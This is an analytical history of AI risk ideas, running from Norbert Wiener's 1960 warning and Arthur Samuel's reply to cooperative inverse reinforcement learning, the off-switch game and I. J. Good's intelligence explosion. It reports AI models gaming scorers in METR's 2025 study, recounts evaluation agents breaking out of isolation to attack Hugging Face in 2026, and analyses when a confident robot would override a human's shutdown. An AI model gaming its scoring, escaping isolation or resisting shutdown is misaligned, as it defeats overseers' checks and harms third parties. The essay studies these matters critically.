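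Telling the program to maximise profit would keep production at 50,000, though it might then use thinner glass because it is cheaper. Each correction prevents only the failure the owner has already thought of. Admittedly, a real owner would notice 100,000 surplus bottles arriving in his warehouse every day, so the example is more convincing for goods whose harm is less visible.

Wiener also cited the genie from the *Arabian Nights*, as one of several tales in which magic is "literal-minded". The genie is a poor example, because the fisherman who lets him out of the jar has asked for nothing, and the genie has sworn to kill whoever frees him. A reader looking for evidence that Wiener believed in malicious machines could find it there, and the first words of Samuel's reply suggest that Samuel did.

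### What Wiener added in 1964

*God and Golem, Inc.* explains why stating a purpose correctly is so hard. Wiener observed that people seldom need to do it, because they usually get what they want by feedback. They take a step, see whether they like the result, and turn back if they don't. A machine that does its own checking, and that nobody can inspect until it has finished, prevents people from correcting course this way. Its designers, who are used to looking only a little way ahead at a time, have to foresee every step. Wiener said he would hate to ride in the first car steered by photoelectric cells unless it had a handle he could grab when he saw a tree coming.

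Wiener thought vague or half-considered aims had done limited damage because people lacked the tools to carry them out thoroughly.

The book also discusses an engineer's natural answer, the failsafe device. For example, a designer can make a failing pump empty itself rather than explode. Wiener approved of this for dangers that engineers already understand. He thought it had little value against a danger nobody had recognised, because the designer would not know which way of failing was safe.

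Wiener proposed keeping a person in the process. A translation machine could offer several versions of each sentence and leave an expert to choose between them. A medical machine could pick out facts for the doctor without completing the diagnosis. These arrangements are sensible when a person has time to read and think, but they help much less when a machine must act within seconds, the case that frightened him most.

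Wiener also wrote about people he called gadget worshipers, who admired machines partly for their speed. He suspected they also liked that a machine could take the blame for a terrible decision. He compared them to a firing squad that is given some blank cartridges so that no soldier has to believe he fired a fatal shot.

In a February 1964 interview with U.S. News & World Report, Wiener said the danger was "essentially intellectual laziness". If people let themselves become less smart than their machines, he said, the result would be suicide, not assassination. He said companies were using computers intelligently in 10 per cent of cases. He did not think anyone could abolish the knowledge of how to build computers, and compared it to the fruit that Adam and Eve had eaten. But he denied that having a machine obliged people to use it, since countries had sometimes held back a new weapon.

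Wiener also gave his plainest version of the war game in the interview, saying that a computer with the wrong criterion could "win the war technically and destroy everything". He wanted military systems to show what would happen if someone pressed the button in many different circumstances and, above all, when not to press it.

### Samuel's reply at full strength

Samuel had written the program Wiener was relying on, so he was in a good position to say what it proved. His core argument, as extracted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, is that a machine has no will. Any intentions it appears to have are either the programmer's or "subsidiary intentions" it derives from them by rules the programmer also supplied. Samuel held that the machine cannot do anything remarkable until somebody has instructed it how to proceed.

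Samuel ended by arguing that anyone who disagreed with him must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines. Most readers of *Science* in 1960 would have disliked both options, but some of Samuel's colleagues in artificial intelligence readily accepted the second. Burck reported in 1964 that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon considered a person no more and no less determinate than a computer, since genes program him at birth and experience programs him afterwards. The dilemma is therefore weaker than it looks, although it does make clear what anyone who believes machines can have a will must accept.

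Samuel's best argument appears in Burck's article. He held that teaching a machine to be intelligent takes a higher order of understanding than having that intelligence. He expected programs to modify their own rules, write other programs and even design more powerful machines, but he thought people would have to understand each of these processes before starting it. If he was right, human understanding would always stay ahead of what machines can do, and the situation Wiener feared, in which a machine acts in ways its owner doesn't understand, would never arise.

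On this view, a program that does the wrong thing has a fault that programmers can find and fix. Samuel complained in one draft of his 1981 comments that people who shared Wiener's outlook were "flaying the computer for man's failings". Talk of dangerous machines could distract people from whoever wrote the bad instructions.

### Whether it answers Wiener

Wiener could accept nearly all of Samuel's argument about will without weakening his own warning. The bottle factory in his example has no will. Its owner wanted bottles, and overproduction is what Samuel would call a subsidiary intention, which the machine derived from the owner's. By Samuel's account the machine worked properly, but the overproduction still bankrupted the owner.

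The phrase about nothing coming out that has not been put in combines two claims, that the programmer causes everything the program does and that he could have foreseen it. In *God and Golem*, Wiener accepted the first and denied the second, citing Samuel's own experience. If Samuel had foreseen all his program's habits, he would have had no trouble beating it, but for a considerable time he could not beat it. The danger in the bottle factory or the war game requires only that the owner failed to foresee something.

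Samuel's claim about understanding would answer Wiener if it were true, but his own program counts against it. Samuel was a mediocre checkers player, and the program played better than he did. He told Burck that it won only by memory, accuracy and speed, doing in a few seconds a "detailed but unimaginative analysis" that would take a man years. Samuel meant this as reassurance, but it also fairly describes the danger Wiener saw in such a machine, which is that no one can check years of analysis in a few seconds.

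Samuel allowed one exception, a machine as complex as a brain, which might in theory act independently of its makers. Someone might eventually build one by connecting artificial nerve cells and strengthening the connections that led to success. Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell, already had a small device of this kind, the Perceptron, which was learning to recognise letters. Samuel put the chance of copying the brain's connections well enough at about the chance that every American would have a heart attack on the same night. Nobody has copied a brain, but the networks behind today's AI systems learn by adjusting connections, and their makers often cannot explain how they reach their results. Samuel's confidence was reasonable for programs that people write line by line, but he treated such networks as a curiosity.

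Samuel's reply does answer parts of what Wiener wrote. It rebuts the analogies of the Greek slave and the vengeful genie, and it is a good answer to the fear that a machine that improves with practice will start to resent its owner. Wiener had invited that reading by citing Butler twice. The two men also agreed about who was to blame, as the remark about suicide shows. They disagreed about how hard it is for people to say what they want and how long people will have to correct their mistakes, and neither question depends on whether a machine has a will.

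### How others received the warning

Newspapers covered the quarrel over Wiener's warning, and one page that Freethink reproduces carried the headline "IBM Experts Say Electronic Brains Offer No Threat To Taking Over Man's World". Freethink's writer thinks the pushback made Wiener look like "a conscientious Goliath versus a corporate David". IBM had computers to sell, which is a reason to read its experts carefully but does not weaken Samuel's argument. Wiener did have high public standing. He received the National Medal of Science at the White House shortly before he died, and *God and Golem* won a National Book Award after his death.

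Computer scientists were more worried about critics who said that machines could never think. Paul Armer, who worked on computing at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, mainly had these critics in mind when he wrote a paper called *Attitudes Toward Intelligent Machines* in the early 1960s. He wanted to improve the climate for research. Wiener was on Armer's side of that dispute, since his warning rests on the claim that machines can show originality. But a famous mathematician who said that machine intelligence might ruin us was an awkward ally in a public argument over whether it was possible or respectable.

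The U.S. News feature that carried Wiener's interview also quoted Robert Fano, who directed Project MAC, a large computing project at MIT. Asked about halting computer technology before it was too late, Fano said this was like trying to stop a river from reaching the sea, and that people should build dams and waterworks to control the flow. He also compared a computer to a knife, which is dangerous in irresponsible hands. Wiener agreed that nobody could turn the river back. The knife is a worse comparison than the river because a computer, unlike a knife, can keep following instructions that its owner has misjudged.

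Burck's article, published in October 1964, less than seven months after Wiener's death, gives Samuel's views at length but never mentions Wiener. Burck took the warning instead from David Johnson, of the University of Washington, and Arthur Kobler, a Seattle psychologist, who had written in *Science* that military computers might react too fast for the people nominally in charge. They urged caution until people could "determine more perfectly what we want from the machines". Their position was very close to the one Wiener had taken in the same journal.

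Burck called their case one-sided, because it rested on supposition and assumed that people would take the worst possible course. He granted that it made a valid point and that only fools would not pause over it. But he wasn't very worried, because the existence of such warnings suggested that people would heed them, and because a company that left its judgement to a machine would lose out to its competitors. The first reason is weak, since people have ignored plenty of warnings. The second is the reverse of Butler's argument that competition forces everyone to adopt the better machine. Burck is right when customers notice bad decisions quickly, but if the machine's decisions look good for a year or two, a more cautious competitor may go out of business before anyone learns that it was right.

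### Rivalry, personality and weak machines

AI researchers, who might have taken up Wiener's question, had kept their distance from him since before he wrote the 1960 article. John McCarthy, who named artificial intelligence for the Dartmouth workshop of 1956, later admitted that he chose the term partly to avoid association with cybernetics. He thought cybernetics concentrated too much on analogue feedback, the continuous kind found in thermostats and gun controls. He also wanted to avoid having to either accept Wiener as a guru or argue with him. This mixture of rivalry and technical disagreement predated Wiener's 1960 argument, so it cannot have been a rejection of it, but it gave young AI researchers little reason to read him.

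Cybernetics was poorly placed to compete with AI. Wiener had broken with several of his closest collaborators in the early 1950s, and after the war he refused to do military research, while the new AI laboratories grew on money from the Pentagon. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* credits Wiener with identifying many of the mechanisms of intelligence but notes that he gave no clear recipe for combining them into a complete system. McCarthy and his colleagues, by contrast, could hand a student a computer and a problem. Wiener's warning had the same drawback as his theory, since he told programmers to be sure of their purpose but gave them no method for becoming sure.

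Wiener's reputation for overstatement may have made things worse. Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT, wrote *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* in reply to a philosopher who thought AI had failed, and he headed one section "Norbert Wiener Exaggerates". The section is in a chapter on whether AI's promoters had been honest about their progress, so Papert probably meant that Wiener exaggerated how good machines were. On chess, at least, Wiener had been fairly careful in *Science*. He reported that friends expected machines to play at master level in 10 to 25 years, but declined to make a forecast himself.

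Samuel's phrase "almost paranoid obsession" is the clearest evidence about personality. His drafts show that he had some trouble with what he had written. He told P. R. Masani, the mathematician who had asked for his comments, that it was very difficult to disagree with Wiener so much and still write a satisfactory review. One draft keeps "obsession" without "almost paranoid" and says that recent developments in computers would have made Wiener's obsession worse. Computers had become faster, smaller and more capable than Wiener had thought possible in 1952. Samuel treated the prospect of a more worried Wiener as a sad thing about Wiener, when he might have asked whether more capable machines gave Wiener better grounds for worry.

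Samuel's other reason, that the fears had turned out to be largely unjustified, was stronger in 1981 than it looks now. Computers had done a great deal of good, and none had bankrupted a country or started a war. But as Samuel himself said, most of them stored records and processed data. Very few learned, and even fewer acted without a person in between, so the kind of machine Wiener had warned about had hardly been tried.

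Wiener's warning was probably neglected mostly because machines were weak. A researcher in 1965 who agreed with every word of the 1960 article would have found almost nothing to study, because no learning machine was powerful enough to pursue the wrong purpose with any success. *Toward Ethical AIED* (2022), a paper on AI in education, similarly says that practitioners largely missed the importance of Wiener's point until machine learning advanced and left the laboratory. Rivalry between the fields explains only why AI researchers did not at least note the problem for later. Samuel's refutation probably mattered least. It argued against a belief in machine will that Wiener had disowned eight years earlier, and it did not address the problem in his bottle factory example.

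## How Wiener's problem returned as AI alignment

On 31 March 2012 Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the research group now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), posted *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a history of warnings about AI. It had entries for Butler, Turing, Good and several novels, but none for Norbert Wiener. When a reader asked what the exercise was for, Muehlhauser replied in a comment that the old literature might have contained a good idea he had not met elsewhere, but that it had not. Four years later, a paper that proposed a formal definition of the alignment problem opened with Wiener's sentence about the purpose put into the machine.

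### Who brought the sentence back

*Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment*, posted on the LessWrong forum in 2013, treated Wiener as a test case. It was part of a study for MIRI of how well he had foreseen the effects of automation and what he did about them. The same writer had also written the forum's post on the 1960 article. The 2013 post notes that Wiener's worry about literal-minded machines parallels the concerns of MIRI and Eliezer Yudkowsky, then calls his forecasts about jobs naive. Wiener's lost essay had appeared in newspapers that May, but the post gives the MIRI project as the reason for reading him.

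Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, did far more to spread the sentence. He had worried about the goals of AI systems for some years before he began to quote it. The 2009 edition of the standard textbook he wrote with Peter Norvig discussed the intelligence explosion and cited Yudkowsky. In *Of myths and moonshine*, an essay for the website Edge, Russell (2014) credited the substantial arguments about AI risk to Nick Bostrom and Steve Omohundro. Omohundro had argued that almost any capable system will try to preserve itself and gather resources. Russell used the genie and the sorcerer's apprentice, two of Wiener's examples, without mentioning Wiener.

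The slides for Russell's *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence* are undated, but Krakovna's *Stuart Russell on the long-term future of AI* (2015) announced a public lecture in Cambridge with the same title in June 2015. The slides already list cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the method for which Russell's group became known. They quote Good twice on the ultraintelligent machine, but their text does not mention Wiener.

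In June 2016, two publications quoted Wiener's sentence. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, opens with it. Russell also quoted it in Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, where he asked whether researchers could tackle "Wiener's warning head-on".

Russell's use of Wiener is better described as retrospective adoption than as a revival. The 2016 paper alone would suggest a revival, since it begins with Wiener and goes on to solve a version of his problem. But judging by the earlier slides, Russell seems to have had the method before he had the quotation, and the method grew out of technical work he had begun in 1998. However, slides don't record what a lecturer says aloud, and Russell may have known Wiener's article for years without citing it.

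Russell did read Wiener's 1960 article properly at some point. *AI*, another undated set of his slides, closes with an appeal from the end of the article, where Wiener asks scientists to use "the full strength of our imagination" to work out where their inventions may lead. Someone who had only copied a famous sentence of Wiener's from another person's book would be unlikely to know how the article ends.

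Autor and colleagues' misquotation, "interfere effectively", also appears in the 2016 paper and in these slides, though Russell quoted Wiener correctly in Scientific American. The economists probably took the sentence, directly or indirectly, from Russell's circle rather than from *Science*. All these versions also use an ellipsis in place of Wiener's explanation that the machine acts too fast for people to interfere.

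Two books brought the problem to general readers in 2019. Russell's *Human Compatible* made his case at length, and Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) called it "a bizarrely normal, respectable book" that still didn't hide the strange parts about superintelligence. The other was *Possible Minds*, edited by the literary agent John Brockman, in which 25 contributors wrote about AI with Wiener's *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950) as their common starting point. This was a revival, because the contributors were responding to an old text. Russell was one of them, and at a seminar on the book he gave his own version of Wiener's warning. The machine's purpose has to be the one we desire, he said, "otherwise we're toast", a line that the Long Now Foundation's *The purpose that we put into the machine* used as a headline. By 2023 Wiener was an established forerunner of the field. *TASRA*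 (Critch and Russell, 2023), a classification of large-scale risks from AI, listed him with Butler, Turing and Good, whereas Muehlhauser had named those three but not Wiener.

### Learning the purpose from behaviour

Wiener offered no method for getting the purpose right. In Scientific American, Russell proposed three principles: the machine exists only to realise human values, it starts out uncertain what those values are, and it learns about them from the choices people make. He wrote that the uncertainty "sidesteps Wiener's problem", since nobody has to write the purpose down correctly in advance.

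The learning part comes from inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a reward function (a rule that scores outcomes), and the machine finds behaviour that scores well. In the inverse version, the machine observes somebody's behaviour and works out what reward function would explain it. For example, a robot that watches a person make coffee every morning can infer that she values coffee.

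Hadfield-Menell and colleagues saw two flaws in using this method directly. A robot that copied the person's reward function would want coffee for itself, which is easy to fix by making it aim to satisfy her wants instead. The harder flaw is that the method assumes the person is doing the task as well as she can, as if no robot were there. But someone who wants help will often do better to teach the robot, for instance by showing it where she keeps the spare coffee, even though that is a slower way to make a cup.

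They therefore described the situation as a two-player game. The human knows a quantity θ (theta) that determines what she wants, while the robot has only a probability for each value θ might take. Both players receive the human's reward, so she gains by teaching and the robot gains by learning, even without instructions to do so.

Their example involves paperclips and staples. A batch of *p* paperclips and *q* staples is worth θ*p* + (1 − θ)*q* to the human. She goes first and can make two items by hand. The robot then makes either 50 of each or 90 of one kind. Suppose θ is 0.52, so she very slightly prefers paperclips. Working alone, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. A robot that took this as her best effort would conclude that she cared much more for paperclips than for staples and make 90 of them, worth 46.8. She does better by making one of each, which gives up 0.04 but leads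 a robot that expects her to be teaching it to make 50 of each, worth 50.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that finding the best pair of strategies reduces to a planning problem for a single actor with incomplete information, which is still hard but much easier than the general two-player problem. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) presented a faster method and tested it on a game in which a robot helps a person cook one of several recipes with three ingredients. This was an advance on the paperclip example, but the paper described the work as "still far from" aligning a machine's values in the real world.

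### When a machine accepts the off switch

A robot sent for coffee has a reason to disable its off switch even if it has no wish to live, because it can't fetch the coffee if it's switched off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) quote Turing's remark about turning off the power and work out when a machine would let someone do that.

The robot in their game has a plan but does not know what the plan is worth to the human. It can carry out the plan without consulting her. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can announce the plan and wait while she decides whether to switch it off.

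In an invented example, the robot thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that its plan is worth 10 to her and a 30 per cent chance that it is worth −20. Acting at once is worth 7 − 6 = 1 on average. If she always judges correctly, waiting is worth 7 on average, because she lets the good plan go ahead and stops the bad one. The robot therefore has a reason to leave the switch alone. The table shows what happens when the robot is more confident or the human makes mistakes.

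| Robot's belief that the plan is good | How often the human judges correctly | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting | Robot's best move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | always | 1 | 7 | wait |
| 70% | 90% | 1 | 5.7 | wait |
| 70% | 50% | 1 | 0.5 | act |
| 95% | always | 8.5 | 9.5 | wait |
| 95% | 90% | 8.5 | 8.45 | act |
| 100% | 90% | 10 | 9 | act |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the general result behind the table. If the human is rational, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the plan could turn out either good or bad. Once the robot is certain, it gains nothing by asking, and any human error is a reason to overrule her. Overruling is sometimes right. In the paper's example, a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the child switch it off.

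The fifth row of the table is worrying because a robot that is 95 per cent sure of its plan will bypass a person who is right nine times out of ten, whether or not its confidence is justified. The designer has to decide how uncertain the robot should be at the start and how it should interpret human behaviour, and can get either wrong, much as Wiener's factory owner got his instruction wrong. The designer now has to specify how people's actions reveal their purposes instead of stating the purpose directly, which is also difficult because people are often weak-willed or confused.

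The game also leaves out Wiener's worry about speed. The robot announces its plan, and the human knows what the plan is worth to her and has all the time she needs. Russell replaced the part about speed with an ellipsis when he quoted Wiener's sentence, and the game deals only with the half he kept.

Critch and Russell give the "flash crash" of 2010 as an example of what happens without the pause. Stock-trading programs from many firms reacted to one another and wiped more than a trillion dollars off the American market within minutes. People later reversed the damage. No single firm had caused the crash, and Critch and Russell argue that the picture of one human facing one machine, which Russell had used in *Human Compatible*, is too simple for such risks.

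### Winning on points

The systems that companies sell generally work differently from the robot in the off-switch game. Developers give a model tasks, a program or another model scores its attempts, and training strengthens whatever produced the high scores. The score corresponds to the purpose in Wiener's warning. *Reward hacking* means getting a good score without doing the intended task. In his war-game example, Wiener called this "a nominal victory on points".

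METR, a Californian non-profit that tests AI systems, measured this in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). Its researchers gave OpenAI's model o3 two collections of automatically scored programming and research tasks and looked for runs in which the model had exploited the scoring. They found 8 such runs out of 1,087 (0.7 per cent) in the first collection and 39 out of 128 (30 per cent) in the second, where the model could see more of how the scoring worked. One task asked for a faster version of a piece of code. The model wrote code that found the correct answer, which the scoring program had already computed, and returned it.

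The rate of cheating depends heavily on the choice of tasks, as the gap between 0.7 and 30 per cent shows, so neither figure applies to AI systems in general. METR could also count only the cheating it noticed. But the mechanism is the one Wiener described, and it appeared in a commercial product. The cheating did no harm, largely because researchers had time to read the records afterwards.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, working on a cybersecurity evaluation, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's brief independent investigation, published in August 2026, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, although each should have been working in isolation. METR concluded that the attack seemed motivated mainly by an interest in how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than by a wish to steal the answers.

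Arthur Samuel would have objected to the word "motivated", and it does need care. METR was judging from what the agents did and wrote, and the reasons that machines or people write down may not be the real causes of their actions. Still, the finding fits Wiener's account better than a story about rebellion. The agents had a score to earn, and pursuing it led them to break into somebody else's computers, which nobody had asked them to do.

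The timing of the attack also fits Wiener's warning. By OpenAI's own account, the attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and the company worked out only on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out. Until then, OpenAI could have switched the agents off at any time but, like Wiener's patient with ataxia, it lacked the feedback to know that it needed to act.

The break-in shows both halves of Wiener's warning occurring together outside a laboratory exercise, which nobody could have shown in 1960. It does not establish the catastrophe he feared, since it affected one company, and people investigated it and published what they found.

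### What people make of the machine

Not everyone in *Possible Minds* drew Russell's lesson from Wiener. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued there that people should build intelligent tools, not artificial colleagues. The psychologist Steven Pinker went further in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, quoting a different sentence, in which Wiener wrote that the danger of the machine comes "from what man makes of it".

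Pinker thinks that prophets of technological doom forget about laws, norms and institutions. He points out that governments persecuted dissenters when the technology was quill and ink, and that the countries with the most advanced technology now tend to be the freest. Engineers and regulators have cut accidental deaths at home, at work and on the road by more than 95 per cent from their peaks by studying what went wrong and changing the design. He sees no reason why people would stop doing this when they build AI.

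Pinker also calls the alignment scenarios "self-refuting" because they require people clever enough to build an all-powerful machine but stupid enough to give it control of the world without testing it. In his view, they also require a machine intelligent enough to rearrange matter but unable to understand a simple request. He argues that working out what a speaker means is part of intelligence, so a really intelligent system would not make a blunder like turning everybody into paperclips.

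In METR's 2025 study, models could recognise, when researchers asked, that their shortcuts were not what users wanted, and they disowned cheating as a strategy. They had not misunderstood the request. A few pages earlier in his essay, Pinker himself insists that intelligence and motivation are separate, and that being smart "is not the same as wanting something". He uses this distinction to show that a clever machine need not want power, but it explains equally well how a machine can understand what its user wants and still not act on it.

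His argument from testing holds up better, though not completely. Developers do test their systems, and METR's researchers and OpenAI's investigators were doing what he says a safety-minded society does. But the break-in at Hugging Face happened during a test, whereas crash-testing a car does not usually damage other people's property. The comparison with road safety also works only if people can recover from their mistakes and learn from them. Pinker and Russell really disagree about how long that will stay true for AI, which the record of car accidents can't settle.

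Wiener worried both that machines would be given the wrong purposes and about the people who would set those purposes. Russell has taken up the first worry and Pinker the second, each using the one that supports his own argument. The first calls for engineers to solve it and the second for institutions, and a laboratory that runs a badly isolated test has failed at both the engineering and the institutional task.

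### What is left of Samuel's reply

Samuel held that whatever a machine seems to intend comes from its programmer. No engineer at OpenAI wrote a rule telling o3 to look for the scorer's answer, but engineers did supply the training method, the data and the score, and the cheating followed from those. Samuel's main point still holds, because the cheating can be explained without supposing that the machine has a will.

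Samuel's argument no longer offers the comfort he drew from it. When people wrote programs line by line, they more or less knew the rules they were supplying. The engineers who trained o3 knew the training procedure but had to run the model to find out what it had produced. Developers have built very capable systems without the prior understanding that he thought essential.

Today's models are also harder to fix. If Samuel's checkers program had followed a bad rule, he could have found the rule and changed it. Developers who catch a model cheating can change the scoring and retrain it. But they can penalise only the cheating they detect, and the model will still be rewarded for any they miss.

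His complaint that people blame computers for human failings has held up best. OpenAI designed the July evaluation and chose the barriers that were supposed to contain the agents. A court could decide who should pay for the damage at Hugging Face without settling whether the agents had intentions of their own.

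## I. J. Good's intelligence explosion, 1959 to 2026

Unlike Wiener, who warned that a fast machine could do damage without being clever, I. J. Good wrote about a machine cleverer than any person. For decades he thought people badly needed one. Good was a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on German ciphers at Bletchley Park, where he was one of the main users of Colossus, an early electronic computer. He moved to Virginia Tech in 1967.

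*Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from documentary filmmaker James Barrat's book on AI, tells Good's story from the papers and memories of his friends. Barrat writes that people who discuss the future of AI nearly always quote one paragraph from Good's 1965 paper, but almost always leave out the paper's first sentence and the paragraph's last clause, both of which change the paragraph's meaning.

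### Machines that improve machines, 1951–1962

Good gave a lecture at an IBM laboratory in December 1958, and the company printed it in June 1959. Most of the lecture was about the Perceptron, Frank Rosenblatt's network of artificial nerve cells, and Good was skeptical. He repeated a report that Rosenblatt had said his new mathematics replaced his old mathematics, and that the new mathematics was also incorrect.

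Good (1959), in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, defined learning in a way that anticipated the explosion. An organisation with an aim learns if it changes its procedure from experience and so tends to do better. It can also improve its method of changing the procedure, which he called learning of type II, and then improve how it improves that method. Samuel's checkers program learned in the first sense when it adjusted its weights, and finding a better way to adjust them would have been learning of type II.

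Later in the lecture he applied the same thought to design. Once machines could design better machines, Good expected an "explosion" in which they would take over every problem of science and technology and nobody would need to work. The result might be a Utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled it. He thought the important thing was to give them "the aim of serving human beings". The lecture was in print eleven months before Wiener's article in *Science*. Good did not say how anyone would give a machine that aim or what would count as serving people, and Wiener's problem starts with those questions.

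Good's chapter *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), in a book he edited, described how people might build an intelligent machine. Evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, but only about a million of those years were in human form. He inferred that the hard part was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with a baby's intelligence would cost many times as much as the lizard machine, but one with a baby Newton's would cost only a little more than one with an ordinary baby's. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one.

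The inference rests on the assumption that whatever took evolution a long time will also be hard for engineers. That isn't obviously true, since a cheap calculator can do sums that no lizard can. But the last step doesn't depend on that assumption. If genius is only slightly harder to engineer than ordinary ability, a machine that reaches the human level will soon surpass it.

Good expected this to cause problems. Machines would eliminate disease and cause overpopulation, and the efficient robots they designed would put people out of work. The machines would have to offer useful political and economic advice to make up for the problems their existence had created. If America and Russia each built a machine, he supposed that the two would meet at a summit conference and decide to join together ("Oracles of the world unite!"). He wanted there to be only one machine eventually, under the control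 of the United Nations, because several might come into conflict.

The printed lecture shows that the idea of an intelligence explosion is at least three years older than the 1962 talks that led to the famous paper. Barrat says the idea "was born" in those talks. In the 1962 chapter, Good's note to the phrase "explosive development in science" refers to a remark he made in a statistical journal in 1951, the year Turing gave his lecture on machines taking control. The two men had talked about intelligent machines during the war, so it may be impossible to say which of them had the idea first.

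### What the 1965 paper claims

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, opens with a sentence that no modern pessimist would write: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." The argument comes two pages later and takes only a few lines:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
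2. Designing machines is one of these activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

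The third step is weaker than it looks, because Good's machine surpasses any one man, whereas thousands of people design a computer over many years, using one another's work. A machine could be cleverer than each of them without being able to outdo all of them together. Copying the machine would largely solve this problem, since whoever has one can presumably build a thousand. But then the argument depends on what a thousand machines cost to run, which Good's definition doesn't specify.

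In August 1962 the computer scientist B. V. Bowden said on British television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains by having children. Good agreed that a machine with only human intelligence would be uneconomical, but he thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent machine at double the cost. He offered no evidence for this figure, though it fits his earlier guess about the baby Newton.

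Good also tried to estimate what an ultraintelligent machine would be worth. Someone had put the value to the world of the economist John Maynard Keynes at £100,000 million or more, so Good valued the machine at a "megakeynes", or a million Keyneses. He doubted that anybody would spend more than a thousandth of one Keynes to build it. On these figures, the investment would be worthwhile even if the chance of success were only one in a billion. But Good also wrote that "the sign is uncertain", meaning that the machine might be worth minus a megakeynes, because the human race might become redundant. The case for investing therefore depended on the machine being beneficial, and he did not know whether it would be.

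Good's proviso about docility is odder than people who quote it tend to notice. It requires the machine to be willing to tell people how to control it, rather than requiring people to know how themselves. But people have less need of that advice if the machine is already docile, and no reason to trust the advice if it isn't. The best case for the proviso is that the first machine might be docile and its successors not, so that people could get the instructions in time to use them. Somebody would still have to make the first machine docile without its help, a problem Good left to others.

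Good also says little in the paper about why human survival required the machine. He thought it might solve the problems "created by microbes and men" and give the human race a good chance of lasting indefinitely. Barrat attributes Good's concern to the dangers of the time, including the Cuban missile crisis and the assassination of President Kennedy. The missile crisis fits the timing, since Good gave the first of the talks behind the paper that month, but the assassination came too late, seven months after he completed his first draft in April 1963.

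Some of Good's technical guesses have aged well. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to use a vast artificial neural network with many parts working at once, and to learn from rewards and penalties much as a child does. He also thought it would have to handle ordinary language very well, so that its instructor could teach it quickly and it could later teach the instructor.

Good's predictions of when the machine would be built were wrong. In 1962 he guessed 1978, "for what it is worth". In his 1965 paper he called it "more probable than not" that someone would build it within the twentieth century, and nobody did. These failures show that Good, a leading expert on estimating probabilities, was badly overconfident about how hard the first machine would be to build. They don't refute his argument for an intelligence explosion, which doesn't include a date, but the argument does depend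 on similar guesses about how hard the second and third machines would be to build.

### When improvement runs away

Good's premises imply that each machine can design a better one, but not how much better or how soon. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who took up Good's argument, wrote a long paper on these questions, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. The post that announced it, *New report*, asks what return people or machines get from an investment in thinking, whether they can reinvest that return to become smarter still, and whether the process will "die out or blow up".

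A simple equation separates the cases:

dI/dt = c·I^r

Here *I* is the intelligence of whatever is doing the research, and dI/dt is the rate at which it grows. The constant *c* sets the initial pace, and the exponent *r* measures how strongly the pace depends on intelligence. If *r* is 1, doubling intelligence doubles the pace. If *r* is 0.5, doubling intelligence raises the pace by only 41 per cent, perhaps because the easy improvements have already been made. If *r* is 1.5, doubling intelligence makes progress 2.8 times as fast.

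The table starts with an intelligence of 1 and uses *c* = 0.1 per year.

| Value of r | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 19 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 2.25 | 3.8 | 4 |
| 1 | 1.65 | 2.72 | 6.7 | 7.4 |
| 1.5 | 1.78 | 4 | 400 | no finite value |

When *r* is below 1, intelligence keeps growing, but each doubling takes longer than the last. In the first row, the first doubling takes about 8 years and the second about 12. When *r* is 1, growth is exponential, like money at compound interest, and every doubling takes 6.9 years. When *r* is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last. The doublings take 5.9 years, then 4.1, then 2.9, and the equation reaches infinity at 20 years.

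Real machines would run short of chips or electricity, or have to wait for the results of experiments, long before they became infinitely intelligent. The infinity means that nothing in the research itself slows the growth, so something outside the research has to slow it.

Under this equation, machines could leave people far behind even if *r* were well below 1, because the starting pace also matters. With *r* = 0.5 and *c* = 10 instead of 0.1, intelligence would grow 36-fold in the first year. Critics who show that returns diminish have therefore not shown that people would have time to react.

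The other is that the three rows are hard to tell apart early on. After five years they differ by about 14 per cent, which is less than anyone could reliably measure in something as vague as intelligence. Someone living through the early years of an explosion might have no good way of knowing that it was happening.

Growth can also level off if the gains shrink fast enough. Suppose the first machine scores 100 and designs one that scores 120, and each later gain is half the one before. The next scores are 130, 135, 137.5 and 138.75. Every machine designs a better one, as Good requires, but none ever reaches 140. If the cleverest person scores 90, all these machines are more intelligent than any person, but it would be a stretch to call their progress an explosion.

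However, shrinking gains do not guarantee a ceiling. If they were 20, then 20/2, then 20/3 and so on, the total would eventually pass any limit, although it would take 83 generations to reach 200. Somebody has to measure the gains to know which pattern they follow. They cannot be deduced from Good's definition of the machine, so he was not justified in writing "unquestionably".

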